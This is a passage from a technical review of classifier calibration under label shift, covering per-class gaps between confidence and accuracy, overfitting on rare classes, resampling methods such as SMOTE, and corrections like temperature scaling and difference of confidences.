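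That is usually the case for the rarer class. When a class is rare, most inputs have scores below ½, including many doubtful ones that the model gives a 10% or 30% chance of being in the class. The model predicts the common class for all of these inputs, so it misses every rare example among them. As a result, it predicts the rare class less often than the class occurs. In the two-score example, it predicts the rare class 20% of the time instead of 26%.

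There are exceptions in which the rare class has a negative gap. Suppose a calibrated model gives a score of 0.01 to 80% of inputs and 0.7 to the rest. Class 1 then makes up 14.8% of the data. The model misses very few class 1 examples but raises many false alarms, so $p_1 g_1$ is 0.008 − 0.042 = −0.034, and the gap for class 1 is −0.23. A screening model that flags every suspicious case could behave like this. The sign of the gap depends on whether the doubtful inputs score above or below ½.

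*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) shows that, over a whole dataset, a perfectly calibrated classifier's odds of a correct prediction equal its mean confidence on wrong predictions divided by its mean 1 − S on correct ones. For the two-score classifier, these values are 0.9 and 0.1, and their ratio matches its odds of nine to one. The excess confidence on errors and the missing confidence on correct predictions offset each other over the whole dataset but not within each class, because class 1 accounts for 80 of the 100 errors per thousand inputs but only 180 of the 900 correct predictions.

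The identity also gives the error of mean confidence on any target. Since $g_1 - g_0$ equals $p_1 g_1 / (p_0 p_1)$ for a calibrated classifier, the error under label shift is

$$e(q) = \frac{q_1 - p_1}{p_0\, p_1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(1-\eta);\ \eta < \tfrac12\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(1-\eta);\ \eta > \tfrac12\bigr]\Bigr)$$

At $q_1 = 0.8$ this gives 0.54/0.1924 × 0.054 = 0.152, as before. Everything in the formula except $q_1$ comes from the scores on source data, because $p_1$ is their average. Developers of a calibrated binary classifier can therefore calculate its class gaps without labels, although they need labels to check whether it is calibrated.

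### The best possible classifier

Better training can't remove these gaps in general. The best possible, or Bayes-optimal, classifier outputs the true probability of each class given the input. It is fully calibrated and no other classifier makes fewer mistakes on the source data. The classifier in the bell-curve example of Podkopaev and Ramdas is of this kind, and it still loses its calibration under label shift. The inputs in their simulation are points in a plane, centred on (−1, 0) for class 0 and (1, 0) for class 1. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input with source score η belongs to class 1 in the target:

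$$\eta_Q = \frac{w_1 \eta}{w_1 \eta + w_0 (1 - \eta)}, \qquad w_y = \frac{q_y}{p_y}$$

When class 1 grows from 50% to 80% of the data, $w_1$ is 1.6 and $w_0$ is 0.4. Podkopaev and Ramdas marked the strip of the plane where the source score lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the classifier were still calibrated, about half of the target points in this strip would belong to each class, but most belonged to class 1. The formula gives true probabilities of class 1 from 0.73 to 0.86 there. At confidence 0.9, predictions of class 1 are right 97% of the time on the target, and predictions of class 0 only 69%.

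They then replaced the ideal classifier with one that estimates the two bell curves from data, and set its probabilities to the class shares measured in bins of source data. Its reliability curve, which plots how often a class occurs against its predicted probability, moved off the diagonal when they tested it on the target data. Adjusting the shares with the formula above brought the curve almost back to the diagonal, whether they used the true class frequencies or estimated ones.

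The two terms of the identity are equal in this simulation, so the class gaps are zero. Changing the source frequencies creates gaps even if the bell curves stay the same. If class 1 makes up 20% of the source data, the Bayes-optimal classifier gets about 75% of class 1 right, with a mean confidence of about 0.84 on that class. Its gaps are roughly +0.09 for class 1 and −0.02 for class 0. If class 1 then grew to 80% of the data, mean confidence would overestimate accuracy by about seven percentage points.

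### Underconfident predictions and overconfident examples

The rarer class has a positive gap, although *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* (2023) and Li and colleagues report that models trained on imbalanced data are more overconfident towards the common classes. Both results can hold because grouping examples by predicted class can reverse the sign of the error, as it does in the following example.

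In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 100 belong to a rare class and 900 to a common one. The model labels 50 of the rare cases correctly, with an average confidence of 0.8, and labels the other 50 as common, with an average confidence of 0.9. It labels 5 of the common cases as rare, with confidence 0.8, and the other 895 correctly, with confidence 0.97.

| Group | Cases | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference |
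|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rare | 55 | 0.909 | 0.800 | −0.109 |
| Truly rare | 100 | 0.500 | 0.850 | +0.350 |
| Predicted common | 945 | 0.947 | 0.966 | +0.019 |
| Truly common | 900 | 0.994 | 0.969 | −0.025 |

The sign reverses for both classes. Both groupings for the rare class include the 50 cases that the model recognises. Grouping by predicted class adds the 5 false alarms, and grouping by true class adds the 50 misses. For any classifier and any number of classes,

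$$p_y g_y = \mathbb{E}[S - C;\ \hat Y = y] + \mathbb{E}[S;\ Y = y, \hat Y \neq y] - \mathbb{E}[S;\ \hat Y = y, Y \neq y]$$

The terms on the right are the excess confidence on predictions of class y, the confidence on missed examples of y, and the confidence on false predictions of y. For the rare class, the right side is −0.006 + 0.045 − 0.004 = 0.035, and dividing by 0.1 gives the gap of +0.35. Top-label calibration sets the first term to zero but leaves the other two in place. With two classes, those two are the terms of the η(1 − η) identity.

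*Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* used balanced test data, which makes the contrast stronger. If the rare class rises to half of the data in the example, predictions of the common class are right only 67% of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.95, and predictions of the rare class are right 99% of the time, with confidence still at 0.8. The differences for the predicted classes become +0.28 and −0.19, while the class gaps remain +0.35 and −0.025.

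Part of the confusion comes from using "overconfident" for different errors. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) uses the word only for scores that are too far from 0.5 in both directions, and calls a model biased towards a class if its scores are consistently too high or too low. A model biased towards the common class is overconfident when it predicts that class and underconfident when it predicts the rare one, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found.

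*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes models as underconfident on hard examples from rarer parts of the data. "Underconfident" here probably means that the model gives the correct label a low probability, since the paper concerns detectors that score how far an example's label can be trusted. In the 1,000-case example, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on half of the rare cases and 0.1 on the other half, an average of 0.45. In the cases at 0.1, the model also has high confidence in the wrong class.

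*Calibrate* (2022), which presents an interactive tool for inspecting model probabilities, reports that predictions for the minority class became more overconfident as imbalance grew. The minority curves in its reliability diagrams fell below the diagonal, meaning the class occurred less often than the model predicted. Resampling the training data to balance the classes made the overconfidence worse. Reliability diagrams group by the model's output, so this result does conflict with the pattern that Li and colleagues found. The error on rare predictions therefore seems to depend on the model and its training.

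### Class differences that aggregate measures hide

A classifier can have a low ECE and still do badly on a rare class. Panchenko and colleagues prove that if a classifier is overconfident at almost every confidence level, its ECE is at most about its error rate. Such a classifier with 99% accuracy therefore has an ECE of at most about 0.01, even if it misses every example of a class that makes up 0.5% of the data. Splitting the ECE into overconfidence and underconfidence, as *V-ECE* (2026) does, doesn't help, because both parts still condition on the output and both are zero for the two-score classifier.

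Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) criticised the ECE in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* for not treating each class separately. Errors in opposite directions can fall into the same bin and cancel, so a poorly calibrated model can have an ECE close to zero. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found that calibration error varied widely between classes. They also tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin, and compared the ECE with a version that computes the error for each class before averaging.

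| Dataset and measure | Uncorrected | One set of bins for all classes | Separate bins for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, error by class | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ImageNet, error by class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, ordinary binning removed more than three quarters of the ECE but only about a fifth of the error by class. Separate bins reduced the error by class more but raised the ECE above its uncorrected value, so a developer who looked only at the ECE would reject them. Some of the error by class is probably noise, because so many classes leave few examples per bin and chance deviations do not cancel in an average of absolute values.

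Gupta and Ramdas found similar differences inside single bins when they tested a ResNet-50 image classifier on CIFAR-10. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, mean confidence was 0.545 and accuracy was nearly the same. But accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and about 0.9 for another. These two figures come from few images, because nearly 92% of predictions had a confidence above 0.9. Over all bins, the error calculated separately for each predicted class was often two to three times the ECE.

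Jiang and colleagues compared individual classes with a pooled measure, which they call *class-aggregated calibration*. It collects all the probabilities of size s that the model gives to any class, and requires that a share s of them belong to the true class:

$$\frac{\sum_k \Pr\bigl(Y = k,\ f_k(X) = s\bigr)}{\sum_k \Pr\bigl(f_k(X) = s\bigr)} = s$$

Class-wise calibration implies this condition, but the condition can hold without it because errors in different classes can cancel in the sums. Jiang and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and took the share of networks voting for a class as its probability. The pooled curves were close to the diagonal, while the curves for five randomly chosen classes were much further from it. They concluded that pooling smooths out errors in individual classes, and observed a similar effect for the ECE. Individual classes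 also have fewer test images, so their curves would vary more even in a calibrated ensemble.

Jiang and colleagues wanted to estimate accuracy without labels, from how often two separately trained networks disagree. They proved that if an ensemble meets the pooled condition on a dataset, the average disagreement between its members equals their average error. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that the condition is so strong that the result follows almost immediately, and that checking it on new data requires the missing labels. They also found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, networks trained on photographs misclassified 67% of cartoons but disagreed on only 21%. This is a harder test than label shift because the images within each class change.

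These studies group examples by the model's output, while *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) compares results by true class. It built prediction sets for a small language model, BERT-tiny, on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Over all questions, the sets contained the right answer almost as often as intended at every target level. They contained it far less often for questions whose true answer was "false", the rarer class. If such questions became more common and label shift held, the sets would contain the right answer less often overall.

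Correcting for class frequencies can also improve overall calibration much more than calibration on particular targets. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a predictor of whether AI agents will complete their tasks. Correcting its failure predictions for the true class frequencies reduced the overall calibration gap from 0.106 to 0.042, but the largest gaps for particular targets hardly changed, and three of them were still between 0.105 and 0.142.

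Calibration errors can also cancel across groups of inputs that do not match classes or any other known grouping. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) searches for groups of similar inputs on which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident. Its method learns a representation of the inputs and averages label minus predicted probability over neighbouring examples. In a simulation with three clusters, the model was made overconfident on one, underconfident on another and calibrated on the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true local calibration errors.

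When the method was applied to 12 language models on four benchmarks, the calibration error in the worse of the two groups, overconfident or underconfident, exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations. This group contained 41% of the test examples on average, so the hidden errors were not confined to a few examples. In other combinations, the models were overconfident to a similar degree on most inputs, which an ordinary reliability diagram can show.

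Hidden errors of this kind are mistakes in the predicted probabilities, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could reduce them by correcting confidences locally. Class gaps can remain even when such a correction fully succeeds. A Bayes-optimal classifier predicts the true probabilities, so it has no local error, but with the bell curves and a 20% share of class 1, it still has a gap of +0.09 on the rare class.

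## Why trained networks are overconfident on rare and hard classes

In the bell-curve example, even the best possible classifier has a gap that grows as the class becomes rarer. A trained network adds further errors because it tends to memorise the few examples it sees of a rare class and can be too confident about any class that is hard to recognise. Common remedies for class imbalance also change the gaps.

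### Class frequencies in the training data

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probabilities for the correct class. The result approximates the class probabilities in the training data, including the effect of the class frequencies. With two classes, Bayes' rule separates this effect from the evidence in the input:

$$\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = \log\frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)} + \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

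If class 1 makes up 1% of the training data, the last term is −4.6. The model then predicts class 1 only if the input is more than 99 times as likely under class 1 as under class 0.

If the share of class 1 in the bell-curve example falls from 20% to 1%, the classifier's accuracy on that class drops from about 75% to about 26%, but its mean confidence on the class stays at about 0.84. The gap (confidence minus accuracy) therefore grows from +0.09 to +0.58. The classifier assigns most class 1 examples to class 0, with an average confidence of 0.86 in the wrong answer. It almost never assigns class 0 examples to class 1, and the gap for class 0 is −0.006.

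This classifier is calibrated on data with the same 1% share. On balanced data, its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 29 percentage points. A network trained on imbalanced classes can therefore look badly overconfident on a balanced benchmark even if it has learned the training distribution perfectly.

### Memorised examples of rare classes

Real networks learn rare classes from few examples, and they do worse on those classes than the frequencies alone would imply. The original evidence comes from medical image segmentation, where a network labels every point of a scan as, say, tumour or background. Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker first described the pattern in brain tumours in *Overfitting of neural nets under class imbalance* (2019), then found it in four datasets and two network architectures in *Analyzing Overfitting under Class Imbalance in Neural Networks for Image Segmentation*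 (2021). The brain scans had on average 713 background points per tumour point, and the scans with kidney tumours had more than 6,000.

They trained networks on smaller and smaller parts of the data. For brain tumours, the results were as follows.

| Training scans | Sensitivity (share of tumour found) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 65.4% | 85.3% |
| 38 | 59.8% | 85.7% |
| 19 | 56.0% | 83.1% |
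| 10 | 41.0% | 83.5% |

Sensitivity is the class accuracy for tumour, measured over the points whose true class is tumour. Precision, measured over the points predicted to be tumour, hardly changed. The networks still classified more than 99.9% of background points correctly.

The loss came from a shift in the tumour logits, which were far from the decision boundary on training scans but moved towards it, and sometimes across it, on test scans. The background logits were about the same on both. The tumour shift was larger with less training data. In the kidney scans, which had three classes, the rarest class shifted most. Li and colleagues propose that a network can use some of its parameters to memorise a handful of tumours, and that these parameters respond weakly to tumours it has not seen. Background is too plentiful and varied to memorise, so the network has to learn general features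 of it.

Class frequencies in training can't be the whole cause, because half of the brain-tumour training samples came from the tumour class. When that share was raised to 80%, sensitivity with ten training scans fell to 36.0%. Changing the loss to keep tumour logits further from the boundary worked better, as did similar changes to data augmentation. A combination of these changes raised sensitivity with ten scans from 41.0% to 63.1%, while precision fell to 75.9%.

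The study did not measure calibration. Logits near the boundary give low confidence, so confidence on tumours may have fallen along with accuracy. But with two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so a class accuracy of 41% implies a gap (confidence minus accuracy) of at least about +0.09. For stroke lesions, where sensitivity was 18.3% with the smallest training set, the gap was at least about +0.32.

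### A theory of overfitting with unequal classes

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, derived a similar asymmetry mathematically. Their model has two classes, labelled +1 for the minority, with share π, and −1 for the majority. Inputs have d coordinates and follow bell curves centred on μ and −μ. The classifier computes a score from a weight vector β of length one and an offset β₀,

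$$f(x) = \langle x, \beta\rangle + \beta_0$$

and predicts the minority class when the score is positive. The last layer of a neural network has the same form, with the features from earlier layers as inputs.

When the number of coordinates is large compared with the number of examples n, some classifier of this form almost certainly separates the training data without error. Lyu and colleagues study the one with the largest margin κ, where every training example lies on the correct side of the boundary and at least κ away from it. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on separable data.

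Multiply the score by the label y, so that positive values are correct. In the limit of large n and d, the distributions on test and training data are

$$\text{test: } \rho\|\mu\| + G + y\beta_0 \qquad\qquad \text{training: } \max\{\kappa,\ \rho\|\mu\| + G + y\beta_0\}$$

where G is a standard normal variable and ρ measures how well the learned direction agrees with the true one. The test scores form a full bell curve, part of which lies below zero. On the training data, the classifier has pushed everything below κ up to κ, so its training accuracy is 100%. With unequal classes β₀ is negative, which moves the minority's test scores towards the boundary and the majority's away from it. The test error rates are

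$$\text{minority: } \Phi(-\rho\|\mu\| - \beta_0), \qquad \text{majority: } \Phi(-\rho\|\mu\| + \beta_0)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If, for illustration, ρ‖μ‖ is 1 and β₀ is −1, the model misses 50% of the minority class and 2.3% of the majority.

The minority's training scores are distorted more because both classes share a limit on how far scores can move. This limit applies to the squared distance averaged over all examples, and it grows with d/n. Moving the scores of a small class adds little to that average, so the largest margin comes from distorting the minority more. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 coordinates and a minority share of 15%, more than half of the minority's training scores were pushed up to the margin.

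The same cut-off curves appeared when Lyu and colleagues trained classifiers on gene activity in blood cells, image features from a ResNet-18, and film reviews processed by the language model BERT. In another simulation, with 100 examples and 200 coordinates, the error rate on the minority class rose towards 100% as that class became rarer, while the error rate on the majority class fell towards zero. All these error rates are calculated separately for each true class.

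A larger margin for the minority class can correct the asymmetry. It changes the offset β₀ but not the direction of β, and the best choice makes β₀ zero and the two error rates equal. Lyu and colleagues measured calibration after this adjustment, grouping examples by the predicted probability of the minority class. With 1,000 examples and 500 coordinates, calibration worsened as imbalance increased, because the model increasingly overstated the minority's probability. They found the same trend with the film reviews. They proved that the mean squared error of the probabilities, adjusted for the unavoidable part, rises with imbalance, but the evidence for calibration error itself comes only from simulations.

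Much of this calibration error seems to come from the adjustment. With β₀ at zero, the model reports log-odds of f for the minority class, while the true log-odds given that score are

$$2\rho\|\mu\| f + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The adjusted model leaves out the last term, which is −2.9 for a minority share of 5%. But the adjustment also makes the scores of the two classes mirror images, so both classes have the same accuracy and mean confidence, and therefore the same gap between them. The error of mean confidence is then the same at every class frequency, even though the calibration error, which is measured by grouping predictions by predicted probability, grows with imbalance.

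The size of the gaps also depends on the length of β, which Lyu and colleagues fixed at one. In the illustration with error rates of 50% and 2.3%, this gives mean confidences of about 0.67 on the minority and 0.85 on the majority, and gaps of +0.17 and −0.13. A network trained for a long time on separable data has much larger weights, which raise its confidence without changing its predictions. As the weights grow, confidence approaches 1 on nearly every input, so

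$$g_y = c_y - a_y \;\to\; 1 - a_y$$

and the gaps approach the error rates, +0.50 and +0.023. At this extreme the network is overconfident on every class by exactly its error rate on that class. The largest gaps are on the classes it gets wrong most often, whether or not they are rare.

### Classes that are hard without being rare

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of images per class, so class frequencies can't explain differences between class gaps on them. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, measured these differences with a class-wise miscalibration score, which groups examples by true class and equals the class gap. They counted the classes with positive and negative gaps before and after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data. The table gives the share of classes with positive and negative gaps, and the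 mean gap for each group in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Underconfident, before | Overconfident, before | Underconfident, after | Overconfident, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 48.3% (−4.2) | 51.7% (+7.4) | 61.3% (−5.2) | 38.7% (+7.2) |
| ResNet34, ImageNet | 40.1% (−4.8) | 59.9% (+9.9) | 53.8% (−6.4) | 46.2% (+8.6) |
| ConvMixer, ImageNet | 90.4% (−19.0) | 9.6% (+8.1) | 61.5% (−8.9) | 38.5% (+8.6) |
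| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | none | 100% (+4.1) | 30% (−1.4) | 70% (+2.1) |

The vision transformer ViT had an ECE of only 2.2% on ImageNet before temperature scaling and 0.9% after, but its individual classes were several points overconfident or underconfident in both cases. If a target contained only the overconfident classes, mean confidence would overestimate accuracy by about seven points.

Those figures probably exaggerate the differences. Ao and colleagues used half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for testing, which leaves about 25 per class. With so few images, each class's measured gap has a standard deviation of six or seven points from chance alone. A model whose true gaps were all zero would still seem overconfident by about five points on half of its classes and underconfident by about five on the rest.

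Other rows are harder to explain by chance. ConvMixer was underconfident by about 16 points overall, so noise alone should have made only about 2% of its classes appear overconfident, but 9.6% did. CIFAR-10 had roughly 600 test images per class, so noise there is about one point, and differences between classes remained after temperature scaling.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current ImageNet models are often underconfident overall on images like those they were trained on. A ConvNeXt network had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while a vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. These figures group images by confidence and do not separate the classes. ConvMixer is underconfident in general but overconfident on some classes, so its mean confidence could still be too high on a target dataset dominated by those classes.

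Classes can also differ because developers tuned a model on only some of them. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, can classify images into any list of classes described in words. Prompt tuning adapts those descriptions using labelled examples. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that tuned CLIP models were underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. Tuning had reduced the difference between the two highest logits for the tuning classes and increased it for the new ones. The comparison groups images by confidence within each of these two sets, so it does not give the gap between confidence and accuracy for individual classes. If new classes become more common after deployment, mean confidence is likely to overestimate accuracy. Data from the tuning classes alone can't reveal this.

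*Handling Imbalanced Pseudolabels for Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined individual classes in CLIP but measured only their accuracy. It fine-tuned CLIP on RESISC45, a collection of aerial photographs, using labels that CLIP had produced itself. Without correction, CLIP tended to predict some classes over similar ones. A method that separates the logits of easily confused classes significantly raised accuracy on the ten worst classes and left accuracy on the ten best about the same, with images grouped by true class. This improvement suggests that some classes have low accuracy because the model assigns their images to a similar class.

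Language-model classifiers show similar differences. Ao and colleagues also computed an ECE for each true class and averaged the results, weighting each class by its size. When the language model RoBERTa classified tweets by emotion, this average was 7.2%, compared with an ordinary ECE of 3.7%. Temperature scaling reduced them to 6.2% and 2.7%. The average isn't zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because it includes the class gaps that calibration leaves in place. In the two-score example, it is 10.8%.

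*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* found poor coverage of the "false" answers in BoolQ, and larger models gave comparable results. On CB, a small dataset about whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, the prediction sets contained the right answer for fewer than half of the "neutral" examples at every error level tested, while coverage of the other two classes was reasonable. The paper attributes the failure to the vague meaning of "neutral" and the small number of examples, so this class is both hard and rare. These results measure coverage by true class, which differs from a confidence gap, but they show that a larger model did not remove the difference between classes.

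### Resampling and class weights

Developers often deal with imbalance by making the classes count equally in training. They can discard majority examples (undersampling), duplicate minority examples (oversampling) or give minority examples more weight in the loss. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new minority examples instead. It picks a minority example $x_i$ and one of its five nearest minority neighbours $x_j$, then places a new point at random on the line between them:

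$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), reports that independent studies find resampling damages calibration. It counts more than 34,000 indexed works that cite the original SMOTE paper, and estimates that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it. The validation data in those applications also contain synthetic examples, so class gaps measured on them may not hold for real ones.

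A model trained on balanced data overstates the probability of the rare class when it is applied to data with the original class frequencies. This can turn the usual underconfidence on predictions of that class into heavy overconfidence.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared the methods on five tabular datasets with two tree ensembles, random forests and gradient boosting, using ten random seeds. Liu calculated ECE by grouping examples by the predicted probability of the minority class.

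| Method | Mean of five datasets | "Adult", ratio 3.2 to 1 | "Yeast", ratio 70 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.123 | 0.395 |

Undersampling damaged calibration by far the most. Liu attributes the result on the yeast data mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 examples that undersampling leaves, because a control model trained on a balanced random subsample of the same size had nearly the same ECE, 0.397. But since that subsample was also balanced, the control can't separate the effect of size from the effect of changed class frequencies. The changed frequencies alone could explain the high ECE. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would give every case a probability of 0.5, and with only 1.4% positive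 cases its ECE would be about 0.49.

The small effect of class weights may be specific to trees. Each tree in the random forests grew until its leaves contained training examples of only one class, and weighting cannot change the proportions in such a leaf. In a less flexible model, such as logistic regression on classes that overlap, class weights shift the probabilities much as training on balanced data would.

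Undersampling has a simple correction in theory. It removes majority examples at random, so the training data differ from the original data by label shift alone. If a share β of majority examples remains, here a sampling rate rather than the weight vector above, a score s from the undersampled data corresponds to

$$\frac{\beta s}{\beta s + 1 - s}$$

on the original data. With a ratio of 70 to 1, balancing keeps one in 70 majority examples. A score of 0.5 then becomes 0.014, which is the true share of the minority class.

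The correction is exact only if the scores are right for the undersampled data. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, showed that random forests' scores often are not. They predicted wildfires in Alberta from data in which 0.06% of observations were fires, and applied the correction to forests with different settings. The expected number of fires should have been about the same for all the forests, but the largest estimate was more than 40% above the smallest.

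One cause is that the correction formula magnifies small differences between high scores. In a simulation with a sampling rate of 0.03, correction lowered the highest scores of two forests from 0.984 and 0.952 to 0.649 and 0.373. Another cause is that single decision trees overestimated the share of the rare class by up to 23% in the simulations, though not in every configuration. Phelps and colleagues compared averages over whole datasets, so their results don't measure the gaps for individual classes.

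The correction does not work for SMOTE, even in theory. When Liu applied it to gradient boosting models, the mean ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and the ECE on the adult data rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, which learns a new increasing map from scores to probabilities on held-out data, reduced the mean to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE changes the distribution of inputs within the minority class, because the new points lie only between existing ones, and a formula that corrects for class frequencies can't undo that change.

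The results on the adult data support this explanation. SMOTE barely changed the ECE there, so it probably did not raise the probabilities nearly as much as balanced frequencies would imply. The correction still assumes the full increase and divides the odds of the minority class by 3.2, which turns a correct probability of 0.5 into 0.24.

None of these resampling studies measured class gaps, which can shrink or grow when ECE rises. In the bell-curve example, training on balanced classes makes both gaps zero, although the model is miscalibrated on data with a 20% share of class 1. In the two-score example, balancing moves the scores from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.24 and 0.96. Neither score crosses 0.5, so the predictions and class accuracies stay the same, but the gaps change from +0.208 and −0.073 to +0.208 and −0.208. The difference between the gaps, which determines how far the error can drift,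 grows from 0.28 to 0.42.

Recalibrating on data with the original class frequencies can also undo resampling's gains for the rare class. In Liu's experiments, SMOTE raised the rare class's F1 score, which combines its precision and class accuracy, from 0.530 to 0.546. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, then reduced the ECE from 0.061 to 0.021 but lowered F1 to 0.511. Recalibration lowers the rare class's probabilities, so more of its examples fall below 0.5 and the model again assigns them to the common class.

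## Corrections with one parameter, and with one parameter per predicted class

Trained networks are usually overconfident, so developers usually adjust mean confidence on labelled source data before using it to estimate accuracy. Three common adjustments are temperature scaling, difference of confidences (DoC) and average thresholded confidence (ATC). Each has one parameter, chosen so that the estimate equals the true accuracy on the source. A single parameter can bring the weighted sum of the class gaps to zero, but generally not every gap. Li and colleagues therefore gave each predicted class its own parameter. This reduced the error in most of their experiments, but it makes the estimate depend on precision, which changes with the class frequencies.

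### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a positive number T before the softmax, so the confidence becomes

$$S_T(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predictions and the class accuracies don't change. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest of the methods they compared, and often the most effective.

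There are two ways to choose T. The usual one, which *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimation, also describes, is to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. This is the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the true class. For estimating accuracy, Li and colleagues instead choose the T that makes mean confidence match accuracy on n source examples:

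$$T^* = \arg\min_T \left|\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_T(x_i) - \text{accuracy} \,\right|$$

Mean confidence falls steadily as T rises, from 1 towards 1/K, so exactly one temperature matches any accuracy between those values.

The two choices can differ. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[z_Y] = \mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[\sum_k f_k(X)\, z_k\Bigr]$$

where $f_k$ is the scaled probability of class k. The condition equates the average logit of the true class with the average that the model itself predicts, and it doesn't count correct predictions. Both conditions hold at the same T if scaling makes the model fully calibrated. Otherwise, mean confidence can still miss the accuracy on the source data after a likelihood fit.

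The accuracy-matching T makes the error on the source zero, so $\sum_y p_y\, g_y = 0$, where the gaps $g_y$ are computed from the scaled confidences. The two-score model already satisfies this at T = 1, so temperature scaling leaves its gaps at +0.208 and −0.073. T rescales all inputs by the same rule, whatever their class, which is why Ao and colleagues still found overconfident and underconfident classes after scaling.

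Experiments have given conflicting results on whether scaling improves mean confidence as an estimate of accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues note that *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* obtained better estimates without scaling, while *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* obtained better estimates with it in almost every test. Those experiments varied the images as well as their source. Under label shift alone, scaling helps only to the extent that it removes an error shared across classes or makes the class gaps more similar.

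### Difference of confidences

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* introduced DoC, which is the drop in mean confidence from source to target:

$$\text{DoC} = \mathbb{E}_P[S] - \mathbb{E}_Q[S]$$

The simplest way to use it, which the paper calls DoC-Feat, assumes that accuracy drops by the same amount. Write A(p) for accuracy on the source. The estimate is then

$$\hat A = A(p) - \bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[S] - \mathbb{E}_Q[S]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_Q[S] - e(p)$$

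The right-hand side shows that DoC-Feat subtracts the source error from mean confidence, as does the estimator that Flühmann and colleagues tested on chest X-rays. Under label shift, the remaining error is therefore the drift.

The paper adjusts for changes in the classes only for target datasets that contain just some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For those datasets, it takes the largest probability among the shared classes and compares the target with source images of the same classes. This handles missing classes, but not changes in the frequencies of the classes that remain.

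The method did well when the images themselves changed. The paper reports tests of 12 network architectures on six naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and video frames. The average error in estimated accuracy was 23 percentage points when accuracy was assumed to stay the same as on the source, 9.2 points with mean confidence, and 7.2 points with DoC-Feat.

### Learning the relation by regression

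A second version of DoC missed by only 5.0 points. It fits a regression that predicts the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence, rather than assuming the two drops are equal. Fitting the regression requires several labelled datasets with different shifts, which in the paper were made by artificially corrupting images.

The fitted relation can depend heavily on those datasets. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, the regression was off by 38.9 points after fitting on artificial corruptions and by 29.3 after fitting on natural shifts, compared with 47.6 for uncorrected mean confidence. Kivimäki and colleagues object that creating suitable shifted datasets is often infeasible, and that a relation learned from artificial shifts may not hold for real ones.

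Label shift is easier to imitate. Developers can draw samples from their labelled source data with many different class frequencies, then measure accuracy and mean confidence on each. With two classes, both quantities are linear in $q_1$:

$$A(q) = a_0 + q_1(a_1 - a_0), \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[S] = c_0 + q_1(c_1 - c_0)$$

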